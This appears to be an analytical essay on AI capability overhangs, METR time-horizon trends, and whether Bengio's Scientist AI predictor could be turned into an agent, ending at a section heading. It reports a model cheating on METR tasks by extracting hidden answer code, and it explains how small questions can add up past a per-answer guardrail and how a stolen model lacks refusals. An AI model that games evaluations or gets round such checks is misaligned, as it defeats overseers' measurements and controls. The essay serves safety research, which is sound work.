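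But 256 failures don't prove that an ability was absent. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it will fail 256 times in a row about 77 percent of the time. So some of the solutions that seem new may be ones the base model could already produce, but very rarely.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that training can create complex abilities by improving simpler ones. If a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole solution about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises each step to 95 percent, it succeeds about 60 percent of the time. The base model already had the separate skills, but a developer would almost never have seen it produce the complete solution. Whether training revealed or created the ability is then partly a matter of definition. Whether it counts as an overhang depends on how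 hard it would have been to get the solution from the base model, and whether anybody could have recognized it among a thousand attempts.

Studies of the models' internal workings also give mixed evidence on whether training adds new abilities or strengthens existing ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training mostly strengthened features (internal patterns) linked to reasoning that the base model already had. But 13 features were close to zero early in training and grew steadily afterwards. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which outputs the model favored but not how it internally represented arithmetic errors. The two papers measured different things, so both can be right. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), other researchers have found backtracking and self-checking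 in base models too.

The balance between existing and new capability probably depends on the model, the task and the length of training, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes from earlier work. In one long training run, for example, the model kept improving on some difficult programming tasks but reached a plateau on others. Most of the gain on mathematics problems that the base model sometimes solves looks like an overhang, though some of the gain on the hardest problems is new capability.

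Gains from sampling many answers and gains from further training both depended on a way to check answers. A base model that finds a correct proof once in 200 attempts is useful to someone who can tell which attempt is correct. But nobody can quickly tell which of 200 suggested research questions are promising, which also makes it hard to train the model to suggest better ones.

### A jump, or a steeper trend?

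If reasoning training had released a large overhang in agents, METR's time horizons should show a break when reasoning models arrived. The table compares some of METR's estimates with a projection that starts from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and doubles every 196 days, METR's estimate of the long-run doubling time. The last column converts the difference into time, following AI Impacts' method for measuring discontinuities. The Opus 4.6 figure is METR's, as quoted in Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

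| Model | Release | Measured horizon | Projected horizon | Ahead of projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 min | 16 min | −11 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 44 min | 3 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 min | 52 min | 8 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min | 78 min | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 min | 114 min | 10 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 2.5 hours | 15 months |

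Reasoning models were months ahead of the earlier trend, with o3 ahead by eight months. On METR's older set of tasks, GPT-4 had a longer time horizon and o3 a shorter one, which reduces o3's lead to about six weeks. If the long-run trend were slower, with horizons doubling every 210 days, the lead would be ten months. All of these estimates are far below the several years of progress that would count as a discontinuity.

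The result depends heavily on the baseline, though. At the slow rate of improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the jump to o3 would equal more than nine years of progress. That rate is a poor baseline, because it comes from two uncertain estimates and GPT-4o was well behind the long-run trend. Across the 33 models in METR's original data, the trend from 2019 to 2025 was smooth. In its first paper on time horizons, METR also found that exponential growth fitted the data much better than linear or hyperbolic growth.

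In METR's January 2026 estimates, the time horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period, every 131 days for models since 2023, and every 89 days for models since 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that much larger reinforcement learning runs would make progress in 2025 very fast, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks by August. GPT-5 reached between two and four hours, depending on the version of the tasks. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but there was no very large jump.

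#### How far to trust the trend

Part of the early rise may overstate how much the models improved. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR had assumed that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human working time, but they estimated the shape of the curve from the data. Between 2 and 30 minutes, it was almost flat. A 20-minute task is therefore barely harder for a model than a 3-minute one, and going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed this flat region at about the time reasoning models arrived, so some of their rapid movement along METR's scale could have come from a modest gain in ability.

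The doubling time of METR’s time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

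A smooth average can also hide sudden changes in particular abilities. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, gave agents 134 tasks and at least 12 hours for each. Scores on single tasks often stayed flat for hours and then jumped, but the average over all the tasks followed a smooth S-shaped curve almost exactly. METR's horizon likewise combines many tasks. When GPT-5 was tested on tasks near the length of its horizon, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So METR's data are evidence against a large jump in overall ability, but they don't rule out abrupt gains in specific skills like those in the RoboJEPA experiments.

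#### The 2026 measurements

In 2026, METR's tasks could no longer measure the strongest models reliably. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours has a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Whether the June results show a discontinuity therefore depends on how the cheating is scored.

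In November METR published results from a larger set of tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about 16 months ahead on the projection used in the table, although most of the human times in the new set are estimates. *EdgeBench* found a similar pace with a different measure, the speed at which agents learn from working on a task, which roughly doubled every three months among models released since September 2025.

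The lead over the old trend has therefore kept growing, which fits a steeper slope better than a one-time gain from ability the models already had. An overhang also doesn't account for the whole acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a METR assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of that acceleration to AI doing AI research.

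Progress was also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The best model came close, whereas a year earlier every model had fallen clearly short. Faisal also cites an analysis of internal company data by the writer Ramez Naam. In that analysis, time horizons on real work at an 80 percent success rate were about nine minutes for Google's models and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Agents improved fastest on tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning is easiest. Low scores on other tasks could mean that the models lack the ability, or that nobody has found a way to train them to use it.

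### Developers were trying all along

*The Agency Overhang* was right that training could do what early scaffolds couldn't, and that strong predictors contained unused ability. It overestimated the speed of progress, at least in its more alarming scenarios. Models took more than three years, not weeks or months, to go from minutes of work to a week of work, and people could watch the intermediate stages.

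Developers tested each new predictor as an agent almost as soon as it existed. AutoGPT appeared within weeks of GPT-4, and DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to V3-Base within about a month of releasing it. Developers soon brought out whatever ability the known methods could reach. Nobody yet knew how to use the remaining ability, but developers worked on this continuously and had strong commercial reasons to succeed.

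METR's series also can't separate the planner's contribution from the predictor's, because Opus 4.6 differs from GPT-4 in its text training, reinforcement learning and scaffold. A better test would apply the reasoning training of 2026 to the original GPT-4 and measure its time horizon again. A rise from 3.5 minutes to several hours would mean that the 2023 predictor was already good enough for most of the later progress, while a rise to only 20 minutes would mean that most of the progress came from better predictors. R1-Zero is a test of this kind for mathematics, but no equally clean comparison exists for long agent tasks.

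A planned predictor-first program would differ from this history mainly because its developers would deliberately avoid attaching planners for years, so they would have no series of weak agents from which to judge how much ability was building up. Methods for attaching a planner would also already exist, whereas in 2023 people still had to invent them. The history of language models is good evidence that a text predictor can have a substantial overhang, and some evidence that constant attempts to build agents keep the resulting jumps small, but we can't tell from it how large the jump would have been if everyone had waited.

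## What stops someone from turning a Scientist AI into an agent

Language-model developers tried to build agents from each new predictor almost as soon as they had it. The most explicit plan to avoid this is the Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 and are now developing at LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded. They want to build a highly capable predictor with no goals of its own. But anyone who can ask it enough questions could supply a goal, so the plan also depends on who can use the predictor and how.

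### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The design centers on the Predictor, a network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor returns 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030. A scaffold controls which statements the Predictor receives and which answers are released.

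The developers try to keep goals out of the Predictor in two ways. They label most of the training text as statements someone made, with a source and date, so that the Predictor learns what people claim and want without learning to imitate them. They also forbid any training signal that favors a Predictor based on what happens after people use its answers. LawZero compares the danger to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. A predictor rewarded when its forecasts came true could likewise learn to influence events to match them.

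Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, support the design with a bound:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with safety checks, would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit. Among the networks that random initialization could produce, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of error, where error is how far a network's answers are from the ideal ones. C limits how much training can multiply that share.

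They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a Predictor checks a chatbot's messages, and for serious harm to occur it would have to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000. They acknowledge that real errors may not be independent and that nobody can compute C or R directly.

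The bound applies to goals that arise inside the Predictor. Someone who adds a goal from outside by attaching a planner doesn't need the Predictor to give any wrong answers, because the planner works best when the answers are right.

### What the developers concede

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI system poses the dangers they fear only if it has intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. The Scientist AI is meant to have intelligence, very limited ways to act, and no goals. They acknowledge that a user could add the missing goals and ways to act, deliberately or by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and having a scaffold carry out the answers. Feeding new observations back in would keep the system informed about its situation. The parts this question loop adds take less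 work to build than the intelligence.

The executive summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that bad actors might turn a Scientist AI into an agent for military or economic purposes, and that people could lose control of it.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues write that their guarantees "do not preclude" using the Predictor as part of an agentic system. They leave deliberate misuse and the safety of agentic scaffolds out of scope, and list safety cases for such scaffolds as future work.

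The developers also plan agentic uses of their own. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an external scaffold that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the scaffold compares these estimates with safety limits before acting. The developers therefore accept some conversions into agents, and they want the agents that people build to have explicit goals and working checks.

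### The guardrail rule

The main technical barrier is a guardrail that uses the Predictor to check its own answers. Before the scaffold releases an answer q, it computes

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold q))

and withholds the answer if Δ is at least α.

- H is a harmful event that the designers have specified.
- Q(H | c, do(…)) is the Predictor's probability of that event, given the context c and the decision to release or withhold.
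- logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) converts a probability into the logarithm of its odds.
- α is the largest increase the designers will tolerate, and the rule treats a negative Δ as zero.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 percent. It also estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to a harm on the designers' list, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

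LawZero doesn't give the risk of harm if the scaffold withholds the answer, but the rule depends on it. If that risk is 1 percent, releasing the answer multiplies the odds of harm by about 42, so Δ, the natural log of that factor, is 3.7. If the user already has good instructions and the risk without the answer is 29 percent, Δ is only 0.05. With the threshold α set at 0.1, the scaffold would withhold the answer in the first case and release it in the second, although the risk after release is about 30 percent in both.

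Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose a user splits a dangerous project into 50 questions, and each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.09. Each answer passes the guardrail, but together they raise the probability of harm from 1 to 48 percent. Giving the guardrail a record of earlier answers wouldn't necessarily help, because its rule still measures only the risk added by the next answer. Bengio and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest a risk budget for the whole deployment, but leave the details to later work. The gap matters here because a question loop naturally breaks a project into many small questions.

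The rule also works only if withholding an answer is safe. That is reasonable to assume for a question about toxins, but a scaffold steering a car on a highway can't just stop choosing actions. Bengio and colleagues say agents need a cautious default action instead, which somebody has to design for each use.

#### The same question serves a planner

A guardrail and a planner both have to predict how an action changes the probability of some event H. If H is "a toxin harms somebody", the guardrail blocks actions that make H more likely. If a user replaces H with "my company wins the contract" and chooses the action that makes H most likely, the same calculation becomes a planner. Developers can't make the Predictor good at foreseeing the harmful effects of actions in general without also making it useful for choosing actions.

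The Scientist AI may even suit a planner better than an ordinary text predictor does. The developers want the Predictor to learn causal models and answer questions about interventions, which would reduce confounding in the question loop.

### An outside user, the operator and a thief

The other proposed barriers are limits on what people may ask, restricted access, and law. How well each works depends on who wants to build the agent.

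| Barrier | Outside user | Operator | Thief who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | Stops answers it recognizes as harmful | Can change or remove it | Absent |
| Limits on questions | Stop requests for plans, but not tests of plans | Can lift them | Absent |
| Restricted access | Keeps most people out | Already has access | Has already got past it |
| Law | Deters people whom the authorities can identify | Main outside constraint | Punishes the theft if the authorities find the thief |

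#### An outside user

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, write that access will have to be restricted and regulated, but they are optimistic about a safe public version. They propose that users ask questions only in "fact mode", a format reserved for statements about the world, and not about how agents would behave. For example, users could not ask what an expert chemist would do in their position to make LSD. Another copy of the system would filter out such questions, along with those likely to cause significant harm.

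This would block the easiest way to get plans from the Predictor, which is to ask what a competent person would do. But the user could get plans from an ordinary language model and ask the Predictor only whether each one would work. The toxin question has this form. It is about the result of a procedure, not anyone's behavior, so only the harm check stops it.

A strict ban would also rule out many useful questions. For example, Fornasiere and colleagues want the system to predict whether a policy would reduce carbon emissions, which depends on how people and companies would respond. If the filter allows such questions, it also allows many that a planner would ask.

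The guardrail and the harm filter check for harm rather than for agents, so a user whose loop books trains or manages a warehouse may never trigger either. Outside users could therefore turn the Predictor into a capable agent for ordinary purposes unless the operator also limited the number of questions or looked for signs of automated use.

#### The operator

The operator runs the scaffold, so it can change α, shorten the list of harms or query the Predictor directly. Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for every choice the scaffold makes. These audits could reveal a planner, but only if the auditors are independent and can see all of the operator's queries, including internal ones. A loop that questions the Predictor takes little code and need not be visible from outside the company.

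An operator with good intentions still has to get the checks right. Bengio and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards. This requirement would be hard to meet if the operator connected the Predictor to a stronger agent from another company.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" stresses that technical measures alone can't solve the problem, and calls for legislation, regulation, legal incentives and international treaties. These barriers matter most when the operator itself wants to turn the system into an agent, because it controls all the technical ones.

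#### A thief

The guardrail is part of the scaffold, the code surrounding the Predictor. The Predictor always returns a probability, and only the scaffold can replace it with a refusal. A thief who copies the weights therefore gets a model with no refusals in it, and doesn't have to train them away or find prompts that get around them, as they would with an ordinary chatbot.

The thief might not need the question loop either. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor would retain the information an ordinary language model uses to predict the next word. One could recover next-word prediction by asking the Predictor how likely each possible next word is. They haven't tested this, but if it works, a thief could generate text with the Predictor and then apply the methods that turned earlier language models into agents.

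Someone who stole the model would still need enough computing power to run it. Security measures can make theft less likely, and laws can punish it, but neither makes a stolen copy less capable.

### Are the outputs predictions or moves?

Some critics argue that the line between a predictor and an agent is less clear than the proposal assumes. In a forum discussion of the 2025 paper, a commenter called raymond d pointed out that a system trained to classify chess moves by quality becomes a chess player, without any change to the model, as soon as somebody uses its classifications to choose moves.

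Ruoss and colleagues' chess network is a real example. It only scores moves, and adding a rule that picks the highest-scoring move makes it a strong player. But its training scores came from a planner's search, which made its predictions unusually easy to turn into good moves.

raymond d also doubted that people can easily choose not to create an agent. If a hospital always gives the treatment with the highest predicted success rate, for example, the Predictor's answers already determine what happens to patients, although nobody set out to build a planner. Raymond d still considered the overall direction promising and expected the proposed measures to push systems away from agency.

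A reply in the same discussion under *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* arranged training methods on a spectrum, from training a system for years on how its actions affect a company's stock price to training it only on whether its answers match fixed data. The first kind of training selects outputs because they bring about a result, even when people try to prevent it. A truthful predictor's answer doesn't depend on what its user plans to do with it. Somebody might still build an agent around the predictor, but the reply argued that having the choice not to makes an important difference.

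The critics are right that a harmless description of the model doesn't show that the whole system is harmless. The reply makes a different point, also correct, that a predictor without hidden goals won't resist when its operator switches off the loop. This helps a careful operator substantially, but it doesn't protect against someone who wants the loop to run.

The AI researcher David Krueger argued that developers who avoid training methods that encourage agency probably won't get agents for a long time. Ediz Ucar replied that simple scaffolding could turn a perfect question-answering system into a highly agentic one, and that somebody would build the scaffolding even if the system's developers didn't. Krueger didn't disagree, but said that in this case someone else gets agents and the cautious developers still don't.

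### Do predictive guardrails make agents safer?

Even an operator who wants a safe agent needs the guardrail to work. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this idea with ordinary language models as the predictors. They used digital tasks with rules about tools and private information, and simulated household tasks with physical hazards. They compared three arrangements:

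- The agent acted without a separate predictor.
- The agent could consult a predictor but was free to ignore it.
- A predictor checked proposed actions, and the agent had to revise any that the guardrail blocked.

In the main tests, the same language model served as both agent and predictor. The table compares results without a predictor to results with the compulsory check. The digital scores run from 0 to 100. The last column gives the share of household trials in which the agent verifiably completed the task safely.

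| Model | Following safety rules, digital | Task completion, digital | Safe success, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The compulsory check helped all four agents follow the rules in digital tasks, although three completed less of their work. In household tasks, only Gemini's rate of safe success rose, and the smaller changes may be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Terra never consulted the optional predictor in a household task, yet its rate of safe success was 5.5 points lower than when it had no predictor.

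Optional advice was less useful in digital tasks too, where Qwen and GLM followed the rules less well with it than without it. The compulsory check also required much more computation, with agents using about six times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) in digital tasks and three times as many in household tasks.

Zhao and colleagues then tested seven predictors separately to find the cause. High overall accuracy often hid missed risks, because most actions were harmless and easy to classify. Several predictors missed many more of the risks that came later in a task. This is a problem for any guardrail that has to recognize the early steps of a harmful plan.

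They also reversed the guardrail's judgments for the Qwen agent, so it tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones. Task completion fell to 13.7, but the safety score rose to 90.1, probably because an agent that can do almost nothing has few chances to break a rule. A high safety score therefore doesn't prove that a guardrail predicts well.

In another test, the researchers ran each action the Qwen agent proposed in a separate copy of the environment and gave the guardrail the actual result. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, so predicting single actions better didn't remove the remaining violations, at least for this model. Some harms may come from combinations of steps that look safe one at a time, as in the 50-question example.

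Nobody has run such a test on a full Scientist AI, which might detect distant risks much better than these language models. The study also tested the guardrail against agents that made mistakes, not against people trying to get around it. The results support compulsory checks for some digital work but give little reason to rely on those checks alone.

### Who can close the gap

The barriers determine who can close the gap between the predictor and the agents built on it, but not how large the gap is. In the earlier example, today's agents complete 20 percent of a set of tasks, and the best planner available to the operator would complete 60 percent. The operator has an overhang of 40 percentage points even if it never attaches the planner.

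An outside user who gets only filtered answers might reach 30 percent, an overhang of 10 points for that user. A thief with the weights and enough computing power could reach 60 percent, the same as the operator. Stricter public filters would lower the outside user's figure without changing the other two. A better Predictor, even one intended only for science or for guarding other AI systems, could raise the operator's and the thief's figures without giving the public more access.

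## Whether building the predictor first makes the later jump larger

A developer that keeps improving a predictor without attaching a planner builds up an overhang. How abruptly agents improve later depends on the size of that overhang, how quickly somebody can build a planner good enough for the predictor, and how good everyone else's agents are by then.

### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration with invented numbers. It measures predictors and planners in years of joint progress, so a level-3 planner is as good as three years of developing both parts together would have made it. An agent is only as good as its weaker part:

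agent level = the lower of predictor level and planner level

If developers work on both parts for four years, agents reach level 4. If they instead stop working on the planner after the first year, the predictor still reaches level 4 by the end of the fourth, but the planner and the agents remain at level 1. If the planner then catches up in six months, the agents go from level 1 to level 4 in those six months instead of over three years.

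A short formula covers this case and its variants:

excess = W − F − T, or zero if this is negative

W is the predictor's level, F is the level of the best existing agents, and T is the number of years the planner needs to catch up. The excess is the progress beyond what would normally occur in the same time.

| Case | W | F | T | Progress released | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts developed together | 4 | 4 | 0 | none | none |
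| Predictor first, planner catches up quickly | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 years | 2.5 years |
| Planner for a strong predictor takes three years | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 years | none |
| Other developers' agents are already at level 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| Effort saved on the planner goes into the predictor | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 years | 4.5 years |

When other developers have level-3 agents, the frontier moves by only one year, although the cautious developer's own agents still go from level 1 to level 4. The cautious developer could also shorten T by copying the others' planners.

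The excess differs from a discontinuity, which AI Impacts measures from the last advance, here at the end of the first year. The quick catch-up brings three years of progress after three and a half years, so there is no discontinuity, and agents reach level 4 half a year later than under joint development. Building the predictor first makes agents better on a given date than joint development would only if the effort saved on planners improves the predictor. In that case, five years of progress arrive after three and a half years, a discontinuity of 1.5 years.

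The model also assumes that a good predictor can't make up for a poor planner at all. If an agent's level were the average of the two parts, agents would be at level 2.5 before the planner caught up, and the release would shrink from 3 years to 1.5. Jones's Hex experiments, in which search and training could partly replace each other, suggest something like an average. Hamrick and colleagues' planner, whose performance collapsed without good proposals, behaved more as if the weaker part set the agent's level.

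### The missing part

The main argument for a larger jump is that a technology can be useless for some purpose until one missing part is ready, while its other parts keep improving. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), an update on AI Impacts' study of technological trends, describes a clear case. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ocean liners. But planes could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles required until 1919, and they became faster in the meantime. The first nonstop flight took about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the record for Atlantic crossings reflected 16 years of gains in aircraft speed all at once.

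Intercontinental missiles made a similar jump in 1957, cutting the time needed to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to fly that far, so, as Grace points out, anyone who followed rocket progress could have predicted the jump.

For an agent, the planner would be the missing part, as range was for planes. These cases also show that the simple model leaves out thresholds. Range took 16 years to develop, but a plane that could fly only halfway across the ocean could not make the crossing. Many long tasks have a similar threshold, so a planner that improves slowly could still produce a sudden jump on those tasks, even if agents' average ability rose smoothly.

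People would also have less time to learn from weak agents. Under joint development in the model, they have a year to study agents at each level before the next, but only two months per level if the planner catches up in six months. *The Agency Overhang* argues that researchers should examine the internals of many kinds of weak agents, test them in varied environments and understand how their goals form before building stronger ones. It expects this to be far easier with moderately capable agents than with very capable ones. Testing the predictor alone can't replace this work, because a predictor that seems harmless by itself may be dangerous inside a good scaffold.

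How much people would learn from weak agents is uncertain. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a forum post, notes that a weaker system is a useful test case only if its successors behave similarly and people respond sensibly to what they see. People might become more careful as AI surpasses them in many fields, or they might let it make their decisions.

### Agents need world models, but predictors don't need agents

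When developers build the agent first, its ability to predict can't lag far behind its ability to reach goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works, and that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can recover a world model from them.

Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability P, which we don't know. We offer the robot a choice between two goals. It can turn left and then try to have the door open at most k times in the next 100 pushes, or turn right and try to have it open more than k times. A competent robot chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. If we repeat the offer with different values of k and its choice switches at about k = 70, we can infer that P is about 70 percent.

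The theorem limits the error of such an estimate:

error ≤ √[2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence. The failure rate δ is measured against the best possible agent, so an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90 percent as often as the best one. If P is 50 percent and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 24 percentage points for an agent that can handle 11 subgoals and 7.5 points for one that can handle 101. Even with δ = 0.9, the error is at most about 7 points if the agent can handle 1,001 subgoals. An agent that is good at long tasks must therefore contain an accurate world model, even if it often fails.

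The proof requires a finite environment that the agent can see completely, and an agent that makes no random choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to environments the agent can see only in part and to agents that choose at random, although a random agent gives a less precise estimate and its failure rate has to be below one half. The paper also shows that the agent needs to master far fewer goals than the original version required. The result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals, because Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about how the environment works.

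A good predictor doesn't have to contain an agent. A weather model, for example, can forecast storms well without containing anything that pursues a goal. If developers build predictors first, knowledge about the world can therefore accumulate for years without any agent to show how useful it would be, whereas if they build general agents first, the agents' performance shows that at least a corresponding amount of knowledge exists.

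Differences in data and computing needs add to the asymmetry. In the simple model, a level-4 planner with a level-1 predictor would also have a gap of three years. But improving the predictor usually takes most of the data and computing power, so that gap would close slowly. The small amount of robot data used for V-JEPA 2 and the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero suggest that a planner may need much less.

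Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model is enough to find good policies for any well-defined objective without further data from the environment. This is an idealized overhang, because it ignores the computation needed to find those policies. Their theorem also implies an advantage for joint development, because training an agent on varied long tasks forces it to learn about the world. Developers who avoid training agents lose that source of knowledge, so their predictor might reach only level 3 in the time joint development would have taken to reach level 4.

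### Weaker versions usually come first

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) gives the best-known argument against a sudden jump. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. Before any AI can do everything a person can, there should be systems that do it somewhat less well, and these would already transform the economy. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute, presents Christiano as the leading defender of the gradual view, a role the economist Robin Hanson held before him.

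Growth is still fast in Christiano's gradual scenario. World output doubles over some four-year period, which requires growth of about 19 percent a year, before it first doubles within a single year. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reasoning, points out that even this continuous rise is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

If the argument holds for planners, a poor planner will come before a good one, and people will attach it to whatever predictor they have. This happened with GPT-4, which people built into weak agents such as AutoGPT within weeks of its release.

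But Christiano's argument assumes that people are trying to build the thing in question, as a dispute about human evolution shows. Humans are vastly more successful than other apes despite having diverged from them recently in evolutionary terms, which some people take as evidence that intelligence can suddenly become useful. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the things humans are now good at, such as inventing technology. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) If evolution had selected for these abilities, apes with smaller brains might have shown weaker forms of them earlier.

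This reply works for AI developers who compete to make useful agents, but much less well for a predictor-first program, whose developers deliberately avoid improving agents. They would not be selecting for agent capability, just as evolution was not selecting for technology, so it could change abruptly once the conditions are right.

### What the history of technology suggests

Large jumps are rare in the history of technology. In Grace's data, the chance that a given trend had a jump that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once was about 0.1 percent per year, or roughly 2 percent over 20 years. This estimate is probably too high because of how AI Impacts chose its trends. In a discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate attempt to estimate the rate, someone from AI Impacts' project noted that a broad category such as robotics contains many technologies.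 A jump somewhere in the category is therefore weak evidence about any particular one.

However, these rare events contributed about 14 percent of the progress in the average trend. The project's thresholds are also much higher than those that matter for agents, where a jump equal to three or five years of progress could be serious. Even the computer chess record, which Grace calls smooth, has one point about four years ahead of the trend. A low rate of century-long jumps is therefore weak evidence against jumps of a few years.

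Grace also found that the 16 trends tracking product features, such as the size of ships, had about two large discontinuities each, while the other 22 had about 0.3 each. Incidental features were also more prone to jumps than measures close to the purpose of an activity. If this pattern holds for AI, agent capability should rise fairly smoothly while it is the product developers are selling, and less smoothly if they try to avoid it.

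AI Impacts reviewed several arguments for a jump near AGI and found none convincing, though it regards the question as open. One of these arguments, "uneven skills", closely resembles the missing-part argument. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough to replace a human driver, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when it replaces drivers. AI Impacts answers that large jumps are rare even though one kind of system often replaces another, and that new technology can usually assist people before it replaces them.

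If the predictor were built first, people could use it to do the planning themselves. A company that consulted a strong predictor on each important decision would already benefit, so attaching an automatic planner would change its profits less than the jump in agent level suggests. But people can make only a limited number of decisions a day. An automatic planner could run thousands of loops of questions to the predictor at once, without waiting for anyone to read the answers, and much of the jump would be in speed and scale.

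### Incentives to close the gap

Most researchers who build world models today want to use them to build agents. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* studies world models as a way to design agents that can act in many environments. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, describes one-step prediction as the first of three stages. In the second, the system simulates the results of many actions in a row, and in the third, it collects its own evidence and revises its model. Researchers who want to build agents are unlikely to leave a good predictor without a planner for long.

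A wider gap also gives people more reason to close it. If an afternoon of programming could raise a level-4 predictor from level 1 to level 3 as an agent, many people would try it. A wide gap is therefore unlikely to last where access is open, and it would close quickly once restricted access was opened. The gap could last only if something held people back, such as secrecy about the predictor, an enforced law or an operator that kept its own barriers in place. A Scientist AI with restricted access would have all three if its developers' plans succeeded.

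### Byrnes's case for an abrupt rise

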